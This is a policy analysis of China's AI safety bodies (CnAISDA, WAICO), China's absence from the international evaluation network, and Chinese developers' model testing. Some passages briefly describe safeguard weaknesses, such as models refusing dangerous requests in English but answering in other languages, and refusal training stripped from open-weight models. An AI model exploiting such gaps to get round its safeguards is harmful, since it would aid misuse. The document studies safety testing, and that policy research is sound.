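The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of eight Chinese institutions, claims to speak for China, unlike the scientists who sign statements at the Dialogues or in Singapore, who speak only for themselves. It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, but it doesn't do their main job, which is testing AI models. Several of its members test models, yet CnAISDA itself appears never to have published a test or taken part in anyone else's.

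### How it began

The idea of a Chinese safety institute came up in public in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute. Several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the first full study of CnAISDA.

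A month later the Communist Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", listed alongside public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity. It did not specify which AI risks the system should cover. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in People's Daily, added research on keeping general-purpose models safe and controllable.

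The plenum did not promise the testing institute that some observers had hoped for. Several Chinese groups seem to have competed to become the national institute. Organisations with similar names opened in Shanghai in July and in Beijing in September. Yi Zeng, who leads the Beijing organisation, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and showed a UN audience a slide about a differently named network in September. None of these had official status as the national institute by November 2024, when other countries' institutes met in San Francisco. That month, Elmgren and Guest asked in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* who would represent China.

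CnAISDA's website appeared shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, published on 6 February 2025 by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, described the site while many of its links were still broken. CnAISDA formally launched on 11 February at an official side event of the summit. MIRI wrongly dates the founding to June 2025. It cites the study by Singer and colleagues, which was published that month, and probably mistook the publication date for the founding date.

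### What the founders proposed

Xue Lan, who chaired the launch, said CnAISDA would represent China in dealings with safety institutes around the world. He also presented it as a way to carry out the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account from the Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads at Tsinghua.

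The founders gave the audience a text with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. The founders proposed that the UN be the central forum for governance and that safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. They also wanted the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating, and wanted leading AI countries to help developing ones, partly by building platforms for safety testing. The text does not commit CnAISDA or its members to testing anything.

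The two versions differ on points that would matter in a negotiation. In English, the founders call for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, they call for early warning about such systems but do not mention thresholds. The Chinese text is more specific about testing. In it, the founders propose a global group of experts to identify risks and to test and evaluate systems, while the English version has panels for "risk identification and assessment". These differences may only reflect loose translation, but a threshold gives negotiators something to measure, unlike a general call for warnings.

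The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. But the organisers' own English report of the launch uses both orders, so the difference may be less deliberate than it looks. The word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and Chinese officials use it for matters such as cybersecurity and control of information as well as for dangerous AI. "Network" describes the body better than "association" does, because CnAISDA links existing institutions and had no separate organisation when it began.

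### Members, leaders and government backing

The eight founding members are:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which are research institutes;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which both sit under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

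Unlike the other members, CCID has little history in AI safety and mostly serves industry. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues think it may have been included to handle administration, or to represent economic development interests among members more focused on safety.

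Tsinghua is the centre of the coalition, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there. DigiChina found that CnAISDA's website listed ten experts but no director. The best-known figures are Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Fu Ying. Fu has acted as CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although the website did not list her in mid-2025. Xue advises the State Council from outside government. All four have signed statements from the Dialogues, so CnAISDA adds evidence of the government's support rather than of their involvement.

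In February 2025 the organisers wrote that they had founded CnAISDA with the support of the Chinese government, and Fu Ying wrote much the same in a newspaper article. Both had an interest in the claim. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was the first official to confirm it in public. He did so in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Concordia AI. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that this agency might be the sponsor. Even after Huo's speech, AI Frontiers described CnAISDA's relationship with the government as ambiguous. Huo's statement does not establish what the support involved, which could be anything from a ministry's permission to its orders.

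### How it compares with the British and American institutes

| | CnAISDA | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Coalition of existing institutions, with no clear sign that it is a government office | Research organisation inside a ministry | Part of NIST, a federal agency |
| Staff | None of its own in 2025 | More than 100 full-time | Through NIST |
| Budget | None of its own in 2025 | £50 million a year when founded | Through NIST |
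| Access to unreleased models | None known | Yes, for example OpenAI's o1 | Yes, for example OpenAI's o1 |
| Published evaluations | None known | Yes, including Kimi K3 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, including Kimi K3 |

The British figures come from Singer and colleagues, who found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA in June 2025. AI Frontiers found the same later that year and described CnAISDA as an engagement platform rather than the supervision system that the Third Plenum had called for. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended several of the side events, describes CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body and calls testing unlikely in the short term.

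The coalition structure is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Canada, France and India also gave the work to groups of existing institutions, and in China this meant the government didn't have to choose among rival bidders. CnAISDA's founders paid more attention to the most serious risks than some of their foreign counterparts. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

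### Which members test models

CnAISDA's members were testing models before it existed. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identified CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as the most promising Chinese counterparts to AI safety institutes on evaluation. CAICT's Fangsheng platform mainly checks models' output for problems such as gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". One of its benchmarks also seems to check whether a model appeals for rights of its own, which is closer to Western worries about loss of control.

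The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further. Its SALAD-Bench includes tests of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2025 the laboratory published tests of 18 leading models against the red lines and warning signs in the risk framework it had written with Concordia AI. These tests are the closest to a CnAISDA evaluation, but the laboratory published them under its own name.

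Paul Triolo thinks the laboratory has much of the technical ability it would need to act as China's national tester (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). It trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. But training models also makes it a competitor of the companies it would inspect. Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand to see unreleased models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Tencent, or that its results affect whether regulators approve a model.

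CnAISDA has published nothing, but lack of legal access does not explain this, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and can be tested without the developer's permission. Concordia AI, which is not a state body, runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models, and launched a second version on 19 July 2026, according to its *AI Safety in China*. CnAISDA's members could have produced something similar together. Either they preferred to publish separately, or nobody had given the coalition that job.

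### What it has done since the launch

CnAISDA has mainly organised meetings. Its first big event after Paris was a three-hour plenary at WAIC in July 2025, the conference's first main session to focus on AI safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. A revised version of Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments also came out under CnAISDA's name. All this is useful evidence of what people close to the government could say in public, but none of it involved CnAISDA examining a model.

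On 18 July 2026, during that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation. The co-hosts were three Tsinghua centres and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. The only detailed account is the organisers' own, the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

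Yao opened the meeting by presenting his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automating the evaluation of frontier models. He argued that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat. Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model", a scale for grading how well developed an organisation's safety work is. Participants then discussed the mutual recognition of standards and what safety institutes should do.

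More than 70 people took part, including members of WAIC delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies in China. The organisers do not name any of the foreign participants or mention anyone from AISI or CAISI. An American in a conference delegation may be a professor or a company employee, so the list is not evidence that the US government took part.

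The organisers reported no joint statement, test plan or agreement to exchange results. They promised only that CnAISDA would continue its research, promote standards and strengthen exchanges with other institutes. Nothing more specific appears to have followed by early December. Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese AI safety covered new regulations, company policies and US-China talks that autumn, but none of its headlines from August to October mentioned CnAISDA.

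The Shanghai meeting therefore leaves China at degree 3 of the seven-point scale. Chinese researchers described their methods to a mixed foreign audience, but degree 4 requires a regular exchange between governments or bodies acting for them.

### A counterpart or a seat at the table?

The hopeful reading is that governments can cooperate on testing only once each has a body to work through. DigiChina argued that China was left out of formal technical work among the existing institutes partly because it had no institute of its own. Singer and colleagues thought that even a body with no new capacity could help by giving foreigners a clear point of contact. Triolo suggested that foreign observers were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because Beijing often spreads such work over several organisations.

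But a counterpart has not been strictly necessary so far. Singapore has worked with BAAI directly on red-teaming, and Britain's AISI has approached Chinese organisations itself. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), and that agreement did not require a testing institute. A counterpart would be most useful for joint tests, but those need evaluators, which CnAISDA lacks. Contact with Americans is harder still because in March 2025 Washington put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer.

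Sceptics could argue that Beijing wanted a voice in discussions of AI safety without new rules for its companies. Singer and colleagues lean towards this view of the government, though they consider the scientists' fears genuine. They think officials supported CnAISDA mainly because they wanted to take part in global affairs. The launch in Paris and the English-only website fit that view. Geopolitechs instead suggests that the government had not yet decided who should be in charge of AI safety and was content to leave things as they were.

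The sceptical reading fits the record better. In February 2025, CnAISDA's lack of evaluations could reasonably be explained by its newness. Almost two years later, it has held a meeting about evaluation but has no known evaluations of its own. This is only modest evidence against an agreement, because a government that wanted one could negotiate through its diplomats and leave the testing to CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

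Permission to exchange unpublished methods or results with foreign institutes would most strengthen the hopeful reading, and regular exchanges would bring China to degree 4. Full-time evaluators and a budget would also help, because Beijing would be funding more than meetings. AI Frontiers argues that a larger domestic role would be stronger evidence that China's leaders worry about frontier risks. That is probably true, but the power to inspect Chinese models before release would be weaker evidence that China would accept a treaty, because a government can regulate its own companies strictly and still refuse to be bound by an agreement with a rival.

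If Beijing instead gave CnAISDA more diplomatic duties and no evaluators, the sceptical reading would become more plausible, and still more so if the power to test went to a body that foreign institutes could not work with. State-led testing is already growing through other channels. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its first round of safety assessments of 2026. In July the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models to address problems such as data leaks and false answers, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Diplomacy and testing are not entirely separate, though. CAICT is a founding member of CnAISDA, and CnAISDA's website has listed CAICT's Wei Kai among its leaders, so foreigners who deal with CnAISDA can meet people from an institution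 that tests models.

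## Why is China outside the network of government testing institutes, and what has it set up instead?

China is outside the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) mainly because the founders did not invite it, and there is no public record of Beijing asking to join. Testing bodies from ten governments use the Network to compare methods and run tests together. China has instead put its diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new intergovernmental body with 38 founding members. WAICO's announced priorities are training, access to technology and industrial cooperation, not testing.

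### From Bletchley to Paris

The international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain invited China despite reported opposition from some American officials, according to Elmgren and Guest. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation, and China signed the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier AI. But Britain invited the Chinese representatives to only some of the meetings, as Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

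Chinese representatives also attended the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement of Intent. The statement declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. China did not sign, but this may not have been a refusal, because it is unclear whether the organisers offered China the text.

In a reversal, China signed the main declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Chinese institutions also launched CnAISDA at the summit.

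China has attended the summits when invited and signed broad declarations, but it has not signed the one text that led to regular work between testing institutes. Three summits are too few to establish a pattern, and the United States has also been selective about what it signs. In November 2026 neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing of models "where appropriate".

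### How the Network began

The Network started work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and help for countries at all levels of development. For testing, the members planned to develop common practices, which "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of national tests.

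The Network's members took on no legal obligations. They wrote of what they "plan" or "intend" to do, usually "as appropriate". Adan and colleagues described the Network at its launch as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a body in its own right. It had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes did most of the organising. It also had no formal procedure for deciding who could join.

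In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name suggests a narrower, more technical purpose. In principle, this could make it easier to work with China, because governments can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on how much risk to accept.

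The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The announcement of the San Francisco meeting twenty months earlier had called the ten members "initial", which implied that others would follow, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten.

### What the members do together

The Network's joint exercises are the clearest multilateral example of institutes running tests together, which is degree 5 on the seven-point scale. Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise on languages and another on AI agents. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part in both.

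In the language exercise, the institutes examined whether models that seem safe in English also follow their safety rules in other languages. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, and an institute that tested only in English would miss this. The exercise also aimed to make such testing more consistent and trustworthy, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The members later agreed that safeguards may work differently from place to place, so evaluations should take account of language and culture.

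The second exercise was on agents, AI systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The institutes worked on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. An evaluator who checks only an agent's final answer can miss what it did along the way. An agent asked to settle a customer's complaint might settle it correctly but also send the customer's bank details to a stranger. The institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods and were not trying to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

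The United States is the only member missing from the Australian lists of participants. If China had joined these two exercises, it would have worked with Singapore, Japan and Britain, but its evaluators might have had little direct contact with American ones, which matters for a forecast of an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

After the San Diego meeting, the members also published a first list of shared principles, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use, because these require different test conditions.

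The members also had not settled how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities, since a detailed method could help someone reproduce the danger. Canada's institute has since argued for being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material, such as weapons data or ways around a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole AI products rather than the models inside them, and France's has written about what to test first when money and time are short.

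In July 2026 the members completed the Network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade. To make results comparable, it advises evaluators always to mark the models' answers by the same criteria, but they don't always have to give every model the same instructions. If the aim is to find out the most a model can do, identical instructions may be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model can make another perform badly. Evaluators should also check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement. They can keep test questions private, because a model trained on the questions may score higher than it deserves.

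This is the sort of technical agreement that negotiators would need if they wanted to tie limits to test results. But the guidance leaves out most of the tests that would matter for such limits. It does not cover:

- tests of agents, such as the simulated network attack in the British and American assessment of Kimi K3;
- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can;
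- studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, compared with an ordinary internet search.

The members plan to work on agents next. These friendly governments have cooperated for twenty months and produced common advice only on the simplest kind of evaluation. Rival governments would probably take longer to develop a common test for an agreement, unless both treated it as urgent.

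China can read all of this advice, because the Network publishes it. Chinese researchers can also use some of the members' tools, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did when it ran its tests with British software. But China misses the practical experience of testing alongside other institutes, any results the members share privately, and a say in what counts as good practice. The last may matter most, because if a future agreement relied on the Network's methods, Beijing could reasonably object to measures it had no part in designing.

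### Why China is outside

The organisers of the San Francisco meeting did not invite the Chinese government. Two months earlier, Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, had said that officials were still working out which scientists might come, so individual Chinese researchers might still have been invited. There is no public record, then or since, that China applied to join the network or that the members turned it down. The network had no admission procedure, so China would have had to ask privately, and the request might never have become public.

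China's lack of a national safety institute in 2024 cannot have been decisive, though it is a common explanation for the country's absence from the network. Kenya and Australia had no institute that November either, and the organisers invited both. China also had not signed the Statement of Intent in Seoul, but this was not an absolute barrier, since Kenya had not signed it either. Germany and Italy had signed it, but they take part only through the EU.

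The lack of an institute made cooperation harder because foreign governments had to guess which of several Chinese organisations had real authority. But the Network has not added China since CnAISDA launched. Members could argue that CnAISDA is not equivalent to their institutes because it has no evaluators of its own. That would be harder to argue about CAICT, the state think tank that tests models.

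Another explanation is that China prefers to work through the United Nations, though it is evidently willing to work outside the UN, at least when it has shaped the forum itself. Chinese officials constantly say they prefer the UN, and the WAIC chair's statement of July 2026 again gives it the central role in global governance. But China came to Bletchley, which was not a UN event, and Elmgren and Guest concluded that it wanted a seat in Western-led groups as well. WAICO is not a UN body either.

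Pride may therefore explain more of China's absence than a principled preference for the UN. Britain and the United States invented the safety institute and led the Network, and Elmgren and Guest suggested that Beijing would not want to be seen copying them. Setting up an institute on the Western model and then being refused membership would be more embarrassing still. Chinese officials also had little reason to ask to join if they expected Washington to block them.

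Security worries are well documented on the American side. US officials have raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. Testing also poses a more specific risk, because evaluators develop instructions and tools to bring out a model's best performance, and a rival could use them to get more out of its own models. Methods for testing cyberattack skills are more sensitive still, and Adan and colleagues thought that members might share them only with countries that already exchange intelligence.

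China presumably has similar security worries, though they are less visible. A Chinese institute that shared detailed results would reveal what Chinese models can do in a cyberattack and where their safeguards fail. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so foreigners can already learn much of this after release. The worry would be greatest for unreleased models, which the Network does not require anyone to share.

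China's absence looks less unusual when compared with that of other countries outside the Network. The United Arab Emirates develops models close to the frontier but was not a founding member. India announced a safety institute in January 2025, and the Network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026, but India was still not a member that July. No country has joined since the launch, not even those with which the United States has no comparable rivalry. Part of the reason may be that the ten members have preferred to keep the group small.

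The best-supported explanation for China's absence is still that it has not been invited. The other explanations mostly help to show why neither side has tried to change that. China's absence is therefore weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept limits on AI, because Beijing has never had to accept or reject an offer. It is somewhat better evidence of American reluctance, which matters for a forecast because an agreement would need both governments. But a government can keep a rival out of a technical group and still talk to it directly about AI, as Washington agreed to do in May 2026.

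### The case for and against admitting China

Those who want China in the Network can argue that Chinese companies develop some of the most capable models outside the United States, and that a cyberattack or an engineered disease could cross any border. If China develops its own test methods, developers may face conflicting requirements, and the US and Chinese governments will have little reason to trust each other's results. Wider membership would also give the Network's standards more legitimacy outside the West.

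Supporters can also argue that it takes time to work out a shared measure of what models can do. If American and Chinese evaluators began only once their leaders wanted an agreement, the technical work could delay it or give opponents an excuse. Starting earlier as a precaution would take little effort, though the two governments may never get far enough to need it.

Opponents of admitting China worry that existing members would share less. AI companies voluntarily give some institutes access to their models, and may be less willing to if they think results could reach Beijing. Members might also keep their best methods for smaller meetings, leaving the Network with little to discuss. Larger groups work more slowly, and China could gain prestige from membership without contributing much.

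How serious these drawbacks are depends on what the Network handles. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing unreleased models or sensitive company information across the Network, even among its existing members, and thought such sharing should stay bilateral. They also listed material that countries could share at very low risk, such as evaluation software, definitions of AI incidents, and advice on which models to test and for what. The guidance on automated evaluation fits that description, since anyone can download it. On present evidence, Chinese participation in this part of the work would have only minor drawbacks for the members.

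As the Network turns to testing agents, China might become both a more useful partner and a riskier one, because good tests of agents often involve hacking. Admitting China would have carried the least risk while the members were still agreeing on basic principles, and they may be leaving that stage.

Adan and colleagues proposed a compromise with several levels of membership. As an associate member, China could take part in working groups and some discussions but not vote. The members could instead leave the government out and invite particular institutions, such as CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, as observers. A single project with a fixed end date would carry the least risk, because either side could stop when the project ended.

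Beijing might find second-class membership insulting, especially if Kenya, which has no frontier developers, had full rights. An invitation would still be a useful test of China's willingness to take part. If China accepted a place in one joint exercise and supplied evaluators, it would move from degree 3 to degree 5 in that field. If it declined a reasonable offer, sceptics would have stronger evidence than its current absence.

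### China's own forums

China presented its main alternative at WAIC in Shanghai in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the government issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan included platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise.

In joint testing, evaluators from several countries examine the same model together and can see how their colleagues work. Under mutual recognition, each country tests its own models and the others accept the results. A Chinese developer would not have to give foreigners access to its models under mutual recognition, but foreign governments would need a great deal of confidence in Chinese testers. The United States is unlikely to have that confidence without first seeing how those testers work, so joint testing may have to come first, even though it is more intrusive.

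The 2026 conference, from 17 to 20 July, was a larger diplomatic event. Official representatives came from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Xi Jinping gave the opening speech, and the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General attended.

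The chair's statement from that conference calls for crisis-management and emergency-response mechanisms "on a global scale", in case terrorists or criminal groups misuse AI, but does not mention joint evaluations. A system for governments to warn one another of such incidents would reach degree 4. The statement gives no timetable for the mechanisms, names no institution to run them, and does not bind the countries that attended.

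The most relevant Chinese proposal on testing is the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, which CAICT launched in July 2026 at a Geneva summit run by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. CAICT asked organisations around the world to pool their testing abilities and benchmarks, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). The initiative resembles the Network's work more closely than anything at the Shanghai conference does. So far it is an invitation, with no known joint tests.

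### What WAICO is for

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement to create WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. Twenty-nine countries signed at the ceremony, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members. None of the signatories named here belongs to the Network, and the United States has not signed.

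The organisation will be independent and based in Shanghai. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement's purpose is to promote international cooperation and the governance of AI, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Safety is therefore one of the organisation's formal aims, but its planned work is on other things.

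CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that WAICO has three priorities. The first is to help developing countries build AI expertise through training, joint research, and exchanges on technology and policy. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage industrial cooperation and open-source development. The third is to support the UN's work on AI and on sustainable development. None of these includes testing models, though a later programme of joint research could.

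CCTV also reported that membership would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. This is an important reassurance for governments considering joining, but it makes WAICO a poor model for an agreement to limit advanced AI. Li Jinjin, a Shanghai academic who also founded a technology company, says in Yicai's *China's Industrial AI Offers Path to Bridging Global Digital Divide* (2026) that WAICO gives Chinese makers of industrial AI a structured way to expand abroad.

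The legislature's Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, and China was the first country to do so. Official accounts of the signing describe the organisation's purposes, structure and membership, but not how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. In November the Foreign Ministry still described the organisation as in preparation.

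China ratified the agreement 16 weeks after signing it, whereas the Council of Europe's convention on AI had only one ratification after two years. China's formal procedures are evidently no great obstacle once its leaders want an agreement, which supports the view that the important decision in Beijing comes before any vote. The speed is little evidence of whether China would accept limits, however, because this agreement requires China to give up almost nothing.

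WAICO's agreement does not meet the forecast target because the United States is not a party and nothing announced about the organisation limits or sets conditions on advanced AI.

| | The Network | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | San Francisco, November 2024 | Shanghai, July 2026 |
| Members | Nine countries and the EU, including the United States | 38 founding members, including China and Russia |
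| Legal basis | A mission statement that creates no obligations | An international agreement, which China has ratified |
| Main work | Methods for evaluating models | Training, access to AI and industrial cooperation |
| Joint tests | Yes, including on languages and agents | None announced |
| Limits on advanced AI | None | None announced |

### Wider rules or two separate systems?

Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. The United States has also been gathering partners, including through Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership it leads to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare minerals. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. So within a month, each power had assembled a large group of countries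 around its own technology and its own account of what AI is for.

The division is mostly about trade, investment and influence in developing countries, and the two groups overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, and its president told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Smaller countries have good reasons to accept help from both powers, and CCTV's report that WAICO members remain free to cooperate with others was presumably meant for them.

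Chinese officials deny that they are building a rival system. WAICO is open to every country, and the chair's statement includes a warning about the fragmentation of AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 governance initiative (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026), and his presence gave it some international standing. But open membership does not make the United States likely to join an organisation headquartered in Shanghai with China as its main sponsor.

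There is only one international testing system so far. The Network has methods, joint exercises and published guidance, while WAICO has no announced role in testing and CAICT's initiative has only just begun. A second system could develop if CAICT attracted partners among WAICO's members and they adopted Chinese benchmarks. The two groups might then measure different things. A model could pass CAICT's existing tests, which mainly cover the content of its answers, and still be dangerous in ways that the British institute tests for.

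Such a split would make a binding agreement harder to write, though not impossible. Washington and Beijing could negotiate a common test without merging their institutions, or choose a limit that doesn't depend on test scores, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model.

Wider rules are most likely to begin at the UN, because the United States and China both still attend its meetings. All 193 member states took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put help for less advanced countries first, while most other groups chose safety. China's emphasis on development is therefore popular with other governments and gives it a strong position at the UN. Because governments favor development,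 a UN process with broad support could also go on for years without discussing limits on frontier models.

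## How much do Chinese developers test their models, and whom do they let check?

Leading Chinese developers have promised to test their models for severe risks, but most have published little evidence of doing so. The clearest exception is Moonshot AI, which measured and reduced the hacking ability of its newest model in October 2026. Chinese research institutes publish more, mostly about models that are already public. Foreign institutes test Chinese models too, but no public record shows a Chinese developer giving them access before release.

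How thoroughly Chinese developers test their own models helps show how much weight to give Chinese statements abroad in support of testing. A scientist or diplomat can call for testing without spending anything. A developer that tests thoroughly has to pay evaluators, use computing power that could have gone into training, and sometimes delay a release while competitors go ahead. A binding agreement on advanced AI would impose these burdens on every Chinese company it covered. If the companies already accepted them, Beijing would have less to lose by signing and could call on experienced evaluators.

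### What the companies promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before releasing them, to define the risks they would not accept, and to publish their plans. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul. MiniMax and 01.AI followed in February 2025, according to Geopolitechs. Two days before the Paris summit opened, its organisers added the two names to a website without an announcement.

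Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made similar promises at home in December 2024. None of these three had signed the Seoul commitments, which AI Frontiers found the Chinese text closely mirrored. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of CAICT, published that text. A revised version released under CnAISDA's name in July 2025 had slightly more on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks, but DeepSeek was no longer a signatory. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained why, and companies face no penalty for dropping out of a voluntary promise.

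AI Frontiers also wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. Z.ai has since taken a step towards them. In November 2026, three of its staff and five people from Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It argues that developers of open-weight models near the frontier need a wider margin of safety than developers of closed ones, because a company can no longer watch for misuse or update the safeguards once it has published the weights. A test result that might be tolerable for a closed model should therefore prompt action before an open release.

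Tse and colleagues take their red lines and early-warning "yellow lines", including those on loss of control, from the second version of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's risk framework. But they leave loss of control out of their own list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it worse. That is reasonable in a document about the added risks of openness. The framework is general guidance, and test results for one of Z.ai's own models would be stronger evidence of a change in practice.

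### Banned content and dangerous abilities

Chinese regulators make companies test their models, but mainly for prohibited content. Kristy Loke explains in her contribution to Graylin and colleagues that 2023 rules on AI-generated content set this pattern. The rules focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. People close to the regulators told Graylin in July 2026 that "safety" mostly meant security and control of information, and they paid comparatively little attention to the misuse of AI for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

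A model passes a content test by refusing to answer a forbidden question, but in a test of dangerous abilities, a refusal keeps the evaluator from learning what the model could do if it tried. This difference matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove the training that makes them refuse.

CAICT noted in a November 2025 report, summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority, judging the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

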